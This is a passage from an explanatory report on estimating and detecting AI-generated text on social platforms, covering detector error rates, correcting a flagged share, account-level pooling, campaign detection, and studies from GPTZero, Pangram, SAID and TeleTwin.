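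Concern that detectors misclassify the work of non-native writers dates from 2023, when detectors wrongly flagged many essays from an English test for foreign speakers. Simple vocabulary is easier to predict, so it can look machine-written. Those detectors are now old, and their error rates can't be used to estimate those of current products.

GPTZero reports that its 5.0 model flagged none of 10,402 student essays, including 914 by English learners. With no errors in 914 essays, the true FPR for English learners could still be as high as about 0.3%. The result is a large improvement on 2023, but the company ran the test itself, and a school essay gives a detector much more text than a comment does.

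Detectors can also flag non-native writers who post machine translations of their own words. Calibrating on essays that people wrote directly in English won't protect these writers.

### Correcting a flagged share

A detector that is too unreliable to judge one person can still help estimate how much of a platform's text is machine-generated. The flagged share *f* contains both correct flags and false positives:

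$$f=\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\pi=\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the first example, the detector flagged 13,175 of 100,000 comments, or 13.2%. Subtracting the 9% FPR leaves 4.2 points, and dividing by 0.925 − 0.09 recovers the true share of 5%. The correction can make a large difference when the flagged share is small. OSM-Det flagged 2.5% of Reddit posts, but correcting for its FPR of 1.7% lowers the estimate to about 0.8%.

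Both error rates must apply to the posts being measured. In the audit by Dutta and colleagues, Binoculars flagged 14.6% of r/Republicans comments from 2019 and 10.0% from 2024. Using the 2019 figure as the FPR gives an impossible negative share for 2024. Chance could explain part of the drop, but people's writing or the forum's topics may also have changed enough to alter the FPR. Sometimes no suitable rate exists, as with XDAC's 27,029 highest-scoring flags among 5.24 million Korean comments.

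The TPR is even harder to know, because nobody has a labelled sample of the machine posts on a platform. If half of those posts came from fine-tuned models that the detector almost never catches, using a TPR measured on ordinary prompted text would make the estimate about half the true share. The formula would then give something closer to the share of posts by people who made no effort to hide their use of AI.

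### GPTZero's scans in 2026

The largest recent measurement, *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), covers 43 million posts that users of GPTZero's browser extension scanned between February 23 and October 31. The extension labels each post as human, mixed or AI. From July to October, it labelled 18% of posts on five social platforms as AI. The share was 42% on LinkedIn and about 5% on Reddit.

The table corrects these figures under two sets of assumptions. The optimistic set uses an FPR of 0.03%, which GPTZero gives as an upper limit for its 5.0 model, and a TPR of 99%, which is GPTZero's result on product reviews in its own benchmark. The pessimistic set uses an FPR of 3% and a TPR of 85%, which is close to GPTZero's performance on the shortest reviews in the test by Jabarian and Imas.

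| Platform | Flagged | Estimate with FPR 0.03%, TPR 99% | Estimate with FPR 3%, TPR 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five platforms together | 18% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| LinkedIn | 42% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
| Reddit | About 5% | 5.0% | 2.4% |

The overall estimate barely changes because the false positives and the missed machine posts almost cancel out. On LinkedIn, missed posts outnumber false positives, so the estimate rises. On Reddit, the estimate falls by half.

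The Reddit estimate is fragile because almost all the posts there are human, so false positives can make up much of what the detector flags. Under the pessimistic assumption, about 59% of Reddit's flags would be wrong, compared with 4% of LinkedIn's. With an FPR of 5%, the estimate for Reddit would be zero, while LinkedIn's would still be 46%. Scanning more posts wouldn't help, because with millions of posts the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the error rates. GPTZero could reduce that uncertainty by running the same detector on Reddit posts from before ChatGPT and publishing the share flagged.

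Differences in post length may explain part of the gap between platforms. Antipov (2026) gives the share of posts flagged, broken down by length, in *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*, a Russian news report on the study.

| Characters | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| Under 300 | 5% |
| 600–1,000 | 28% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 38% |
| Over 5,000 | 26% |

GPTZero probably misses more machine text in short posts, but this alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If machine text were as common among the shortest posts as among those of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, GPTZero would have to be catching only about 13% (5/38) of the machine text in the shortest posts. In Jabarian and Imas's test, it caught at least 80% of the short reviews from every generator. People probably use AI more for long posts, unless those who use it for short ones are much better at disguising it.

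Changes in the sample can also distort the trend over the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that the flagged share averaged 10% early in the year and 19% by July, but the first figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and the second also includes Facebook and YouTube. The figures for LinkedIn alone are more comparable. They rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), though the users and their feeds may have changed.

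### Pangram's figures, and posts compared with replies

In July, Pangram published a similar study, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026). It analysed 1,002,627 posts that users of Pangram's browser extension had scanned since April 24 and agreed to share. All were longer than 50 words. The table compares the two companies' figures for text flagged as AI.

| Platform | GPTZero, July–October | Pangram, April–July |
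|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | About 26% |
| Facebook | 25% | Not covered |
| X | 13% | 10% |
| Reddit | About 5% | 4.4% |
| YouTube | About 5% | Not covered |
| All platforms covered | 18% | 13.8% |

Pangram's LinkedIn figure is an estimate based on Spero's statement that LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned items and 62% of those flagged as AI. Pangram flagged over 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. Its lower overall figure for LinkedIn could reflect the earlier dates, a different mix of posts and comments, or a more cautious detector. The two totals also cover different platforms, since Pangram's includes Medium and Substack.

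The companies roughly agree on Reddit, but this isn't strong evidence of the true share, because two detectors can make similar mistakes. Both companies also sell detectors, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI text is common. Both sampled their own users' feeds, so neither figure estimates the share among all posts on a platform. People who install an AI detector may follow different accounts from everyone else, and a feed shows what the platform promotes.

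Pangram's data are most useful for comparing posts with replies. On Reddit, Pangram flagged 11.6% of top-level posts as AI and classified 98.1% of replies as human. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items, which lowered the platform's overall AI share to 4.4%. A sample with fewer replies could have a much higher share even if Reddit users wrote the same way.

Top-level posts tend to be longer than replies, which could explain why a larger share of them are AI-generated. But when Spero controlled for length, a Reddit post was still 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-generated. On LinkedIn, posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated before controlling for length, and slightly less likely afterward. Length therefore seems to explain the difference on LinkedIn but not on Reddit.

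The figure for Reddit replies is also the most sensitive to false positives. Pangram classified only 1.9% of them as anything other than human-written. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of human replies, those errors would make up about a quarter of that 1.9%.

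## Judging accounts and groups of posts together

A single reply rarely contains enough evidence to show whether a machine wrote it, but most accounts have posted more than one. A platform can score each reply separately and combine the scores to judge the account. It can also combine scores across accounts, for example for all posts about one topic in a given hour.

### Pooling twenty comments

Suppose a detector's scores for human comments average 0, its scores for machine comments average 0.89, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The earlier length calculation gives this gap for comments of 20 independent tokens. If the scores follow normal curves, a comment with score *s* changes the log-odds that a machine wrote it by 0.89*s* − 0.89²/2. For 20 independent comments from one account, the changes add up:

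$$\Lambda=\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left(0.89\,s_j-\frac{0.89^2}{2}\right)$$

Suppose models write everything on 5% of a platform's accounts and people write everything on the rest, and one account's comments score 0.8 on average. One comment that scores 0.8 adds 0.32 to the log-odds of a machine author, raising the probability from 5% to about 7%. Twenty such comments add 6.3, raising it to 97%. At a 1% FPR, a threshold on single comments catches 8% of machine comments, while a threshold on the average score of 20 comments catches 95% of machine accounts.

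Real comments from one account often share a topic, a template or simply an author's habits, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If any two comments from the same account have a correlation of *r*, then *n* comments are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. The table applies this to the 20 comments, assuming the same correlation in human and machine accounts.

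| Correlation | Independent comments that 20 are worth | Machine accounts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 1 (copies of one comment) | 1 | 8% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between comments cuts detections by nearly half. Collecting more comments helps only up to a point, because at that correlation a thousand comments provide as much information as just under ten independent ones, enough to catch about 69% of machine accounts.

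A platform that ignores the correlation will also falsely accuse too many people. If it assumes independence when setting the threshold for a 1% FPR, a correlation of 0.1 raises the actual rate to about 9%. The additional false positives are people whose ordinary style looks machine-like, as may have happened on RedNote, and scoring more of their comments only strengthens the apparent evidence against them. The platform can correct this by setting the threshold on the pooled scores of whole human accounts instead of on separate comments. The conformal method described earlier would then need at least 99 human accounts for a 1% limit, however many comments each has posted.

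Pooling also assumes that one author wrote everything. If a person writes half of an account's 20 comments and a model writes the other half, the human comments dilute the machine signal in the average. The threshold that caught 95% of machine accounts then catches 37% of these mixed accounts, even if the comments are independent. If the model writes only five of the comments, the threshold catches 9%. Flagging a shared account also doesn't show which comments the model wrote.

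For shared accounts, using the highest score instead of the average is useful only when a single comment can give very strong evidence, which is rare with this detector. A person with 20 comments has 20 chances of a false positive, so a 1% FPR per comment becomes 18% per account. Bringing that back down to 1% requires such a high threshold that the platform would catch only about 5% of accounts with five machine comments.

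### An early test on Zhihu and Quora

*Who Said That?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested pooling on real accounts. Its benchmark, SAID, contains answers actually posted on Zhihu and Quora instead of text that researchers generated for the purpose, so the main difficulty was finding out who had written them.

Zhihu hides some answers behind a label that reads "Suspected AI Creation". Cui and colleagues treated a user as AI if more than three of the user's first ten answers had this label, and then counted all of that user's answers as machine-generated. They counted users without the label as human. From Zhihu, they kept only AI answers of more than 250 characters posted after March 2023. Quora has no such label, so annotators judged users there, starting with accounts whose answers Quora had hidden for low quality.

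The team ran existing detectors on the answers without retraining them. These included a detector from the makers of HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and the multiscale classifier of Tian and colleagues. On Quora, both had F1 scores more than 14 points lower than on HC3, at 81.9% and 84.0%. On Zhihu, the HC3 detector scored 96.7%, 0.3 points higher than on HC3, while the multiscale classifier scored 3.7 points lower. The paper concludes that real platforms are harder than synthetic data, but only the Quora results support this strongly. Zhihu's labels came from an automatic detector, which may have selected the answers that are also easy for other detectors to classify.

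The next experiment used all of a user's answers to judge each one. The table compares the accuracy of three ways of combining the scores. The last column is for a small neural network that the team trained on the answers of 100 users, none of whom were among the 200 test users.

| Detector and platform | Single answer | Highest score | Average score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector, Zhihu | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 90.4% |
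| HC3 detector, Quora | 84.4% | 76.1% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| Multiscale, Zhihu | 93.9% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Multiscale, Quora | 89.3% | 90.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| GPTZero, Quora | 89.1% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 95.3% |

Averaging scores improved results in every row by 1 to 4 points. Taking the highest score lowered the HC3 detector's result on Quora by 8 points, probably because the detector already flagged too many human answers as machine-generated, and one such mistake was enough to mislabel everything a user had written.

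The gains are much smaller than they would be if the detector's errors were independent. In the full Quora collection, AI users had posted an average of 49 answers each and human users 30. A detector that is right 84% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would be almost perfect after averaging its results over that many answers. The HC3 detector still got 12% of users wrong, so its mistakes must cluster by user, unless many of the labels are wrong.

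The labels also favour methods that pool a user's answers. Every answer by a user gets the same label, so a method that gives them all the same verdict has an advantage it would lose on accounts where a person and a model both write. Someone who used ChatGPT for four of their first ten answers may have all their answers labelled as AI.

SAID also reports that human readers identified AI answers on Zhihu with 96.5% accuracy. Two people, both familiar with chatbots, each saw 100 pairs of answers and picked the AI one. One got 99 right and the other 94. Picking from a pair is easier than judging a single answer, and under the usual normal model 96.5% on pairs corresponds to about 90% on single answers. The AI answers were also long and full of 2023 chatbot habits. On Zhihu, 76% of them used numbered points or words like "firstly", compared with 18% of the human answers. The result doesn't apply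 to short comments by current models.

### Finding campaigns in a stream of posts

A campaign can spread its posts over so many accounts that no single account has enough comments to judge. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) therefore groups detector results by time and topic as well as by user, to find "micro-campaigns", small bursts of machine-generated posts that jointly promote something.

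A hypothetical example shows why this can work with a mediocre detector. Suppose people write all 1,000 messages posted about a televised debate in an hour, and the detector has an FPR of 5%. It will flag about 50 messages, with a standard deviation of about 7. If a model writes 60 of the 1,000 messages and the detector catches 60% of those, it will flag about 36 machine messages and 47 human ones. The total of 83 is nearly five standard deviations above normal, although fewer than half of the flags are correct. An analyst could be confident that the hour was unusual without being able to accuse any particular author.

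Grouping the flagged posts by user and topic then narrows the search. Eighty-three flagged posts from 83 accounts discussing different moments of the debate look like ordinary detector errors or scattered chatbot use. The same number from a dozen accounts all repeating one claim looks much more like a campaign.

Grimme tested the approach by planting GPT-generated messages in real data streams, which made it possible to check the results against known artificial messages. RoBERTa was the strongest message-level detector, and grouping its results recovered clear patterns in the planted campaigns. This is good evidence for the method, but if a campaign used a different or fine-tuned generator, the detector might correctly flag too few messages to group.

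Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. Nobody has a list of the true campaigns to check these findings against. The rise could be genuine, but a change in how people write could also produce it. In the debate example, an FPR of 8% instead of 5% gives 80 flags with no machine messages, and a big news event that leads everyone to post similar headlines might raise the FPR that much. Supporters of a candidate who each ask ChatGPT for a post about the same speech would also look coordinated, even if they had never been in contact.

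The choice of training data matters as much here as for single posts. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of the same election, trained RoBERTa on tweets that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 8B wrote when prompted to mimic Twitter users. If such a detector misses posts from a fine-tuned generator, as in the experiments by Dawkins and colleagues, grouping its results can't reveal the campaign.

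### Signals from behaviour

Platforms also have data that isn't in the text, such as when an account posted and which other accounts share its links. This data is useful, but mostly for purposes other than determining whether a machine wrote the text.

| Signal | What it may indicate | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A long reply within seconds | Automation | A person pasted a saved answer |
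| Posts at all hours or at exact intervals | Automation | A scheduling tool, or several people sharing an account |
| Near-identical wording | Coordination | Fans repeating a slogan, or outlets relaying one news agency |
| Shared links and simultaneous posts | Coordination | Accounts reacting to the same news |

None of the four alone indicates that a language model wrote the text. A simple script can post a human-written slogan every ten minutes, and a person can paste ChatGPT's answers by hand at ordinary times of day. *Speaking like Humans, Spreading like Machines* (2025), a study of Weibo posts about the war in Ukraine, detects automation and AI-written text separately. It identifies automated accounts from twelve features of their profiles and behaviour, and AI-written text with a fine-tuned Chinese BERT. This design seems right, but the study took its examples of bots from an existing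 detection tool, so its account classifier may have learned that tool's mistakes.

Reply delay is most informative about authorship when the platform considers it together with the text. A person needs more than a minute to type 60 words. If a 60-word reply discusses a post's details three seconds after the post appears, a language model probably wrote it, because a person couldn't have typed it that fast and a stored template wouldn't include those details. A slow reply isn't evidence of a person, because software can delay its replies. Posting rhythm has the same weakness. *Quantifying Bot Impact* notes that political bots can follow a daily rhythm to resemble real users.

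Near-duplicate posts predate chatbots. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* looked for copied messages among 2020 tweets with the hashtags #StopTheSteal and #Plandemic. It linked tweets with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and grouped the linked tweets. It found 14,213 such tweets for #StopTheSteal and 11,905 for #Plandemic, but only 2,276 and 1,563 of them were in groups of five or more. Two people can write nearly the same short tweet by chance, so the larger groups are much stronger evidence of copying. If anything, language models weaken this signal, because an operator can now give every account its own version of the message.

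### Planted campaigns on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much less effective coordination signals become when a language model writes the posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, and added fictional channels in groups of 5, 10 or 20. Each day, each fictional channel published ten ordinary machine-written posts as cover and four posts that pushed an invented claim (one in the quietest campaigns). The table gives the AUROC for separating these channels from the real ones.

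| Signal | Easier campaign | AUROC | Harder campaign | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same words | 1.00 | Each channel rewords them | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Posts include a shared link | 1.00 | No links | About chance |
| Same posting times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded, with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
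| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can easily evade the first three signals by rewording posts, staggering them and leaving out links. Similarity of meaning is harder to avoid. The detector measures it by using a multilingual model to count pairs of posts that are close in meaning and at most six hours apart. This works even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English.

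The count needs a correction for volume, because two busy news channels will publish many similar posts in any case. If channels *i* and *j* have $c_{ij}$ matching pairs and published $n_i$ and $n_j$ original posts, the strength of the link between them is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. In a week, a channel with four campaign posts a day publishes 98 posts, 28 of them for the campaign. If each campaign post matches one post in every other campaign channel, each link is 28/98, or 0.29, and the score is about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, each link is 7/77, or 0.09, and the score is about 0.45. In a week of real data, the median score of ordinary channels was 0.14 and a tenth of them scored above 0.44, so a channel with one campaign post a day would rank among the most repetitive tenth of real channels.

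An AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 was therefore not enough for practical use. In the quiet campaigns, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. At a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector wrongly flagged up to 16.6% of real ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compares words showed nearly the opposite pattern during the war with Iran, when it flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated to these detectors, regardless of their politics.

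In the same study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. The median similarity score of ordinary channels was about 40 times as high as in the real data, and the AUROC for similar meaning fell to about 0.6. Some simulated channels repeated the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged many of these as members of the campaign. Real people who use chatbots are more varied than a hundred or so channels run by one model, so the effect on a real platform should be smaller. Still, machine-written campaigns will stand out less as ordinary users let models write more of their posts.

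Coordination may also cross platforms, which limits what any one company can see. Cinus and Luceri (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, found that this happened frequently before the 2024 US election. Coordinated accounts also target comment sections. Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Manufactured debate*, report that European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their Instagram and Facebook accounts and found political campaigns, commercial spam and hate speech spread by bots. Iran drew more coordinated activity than any other topic. Such evidence can justify removing a network for manipulation without establishing who or what wrote each comment.

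### LinkedIn's measures against AI comments

In November 2026 LinkedIn announced that it would make suspected AI comments less visible. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company has added classifiers that judge a comment's relevance and mark suspected AI comments as less valuable. LinkedIn sorts comments by relevance by default, so these comments will appear lower down. The company also now notifies authors only of "high-quality comments you're likely to care about".

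In its announcement, LinkedIn names relevance and suspected AI authorship as signals. It doesn't explain how the classifiers recognise AI text or mention reply delay, posting rhythm or links between accounts. LinkedIn may well use such signals without disclosing them, since a published list would help people evade detection.

A lower ranking, like a warning label, does less harm than a suspension, so LinkedIn can tolerate more false positives. Relevance is also easier to judge than authorship in a short comment. "Great insights, thanks for sharing!" adds nothing to a discussion whether a person or a model wrote it, so a ranking system can treat it the same way in either case.

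Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, said that tests had cut views of "slop" comments by more than 20% and that everyone would get the changes soon. That figure depends on LinkedIn's own classification of slop. LinkedIn would need a separate test to find out how many of the comments it pushed down were written by people.
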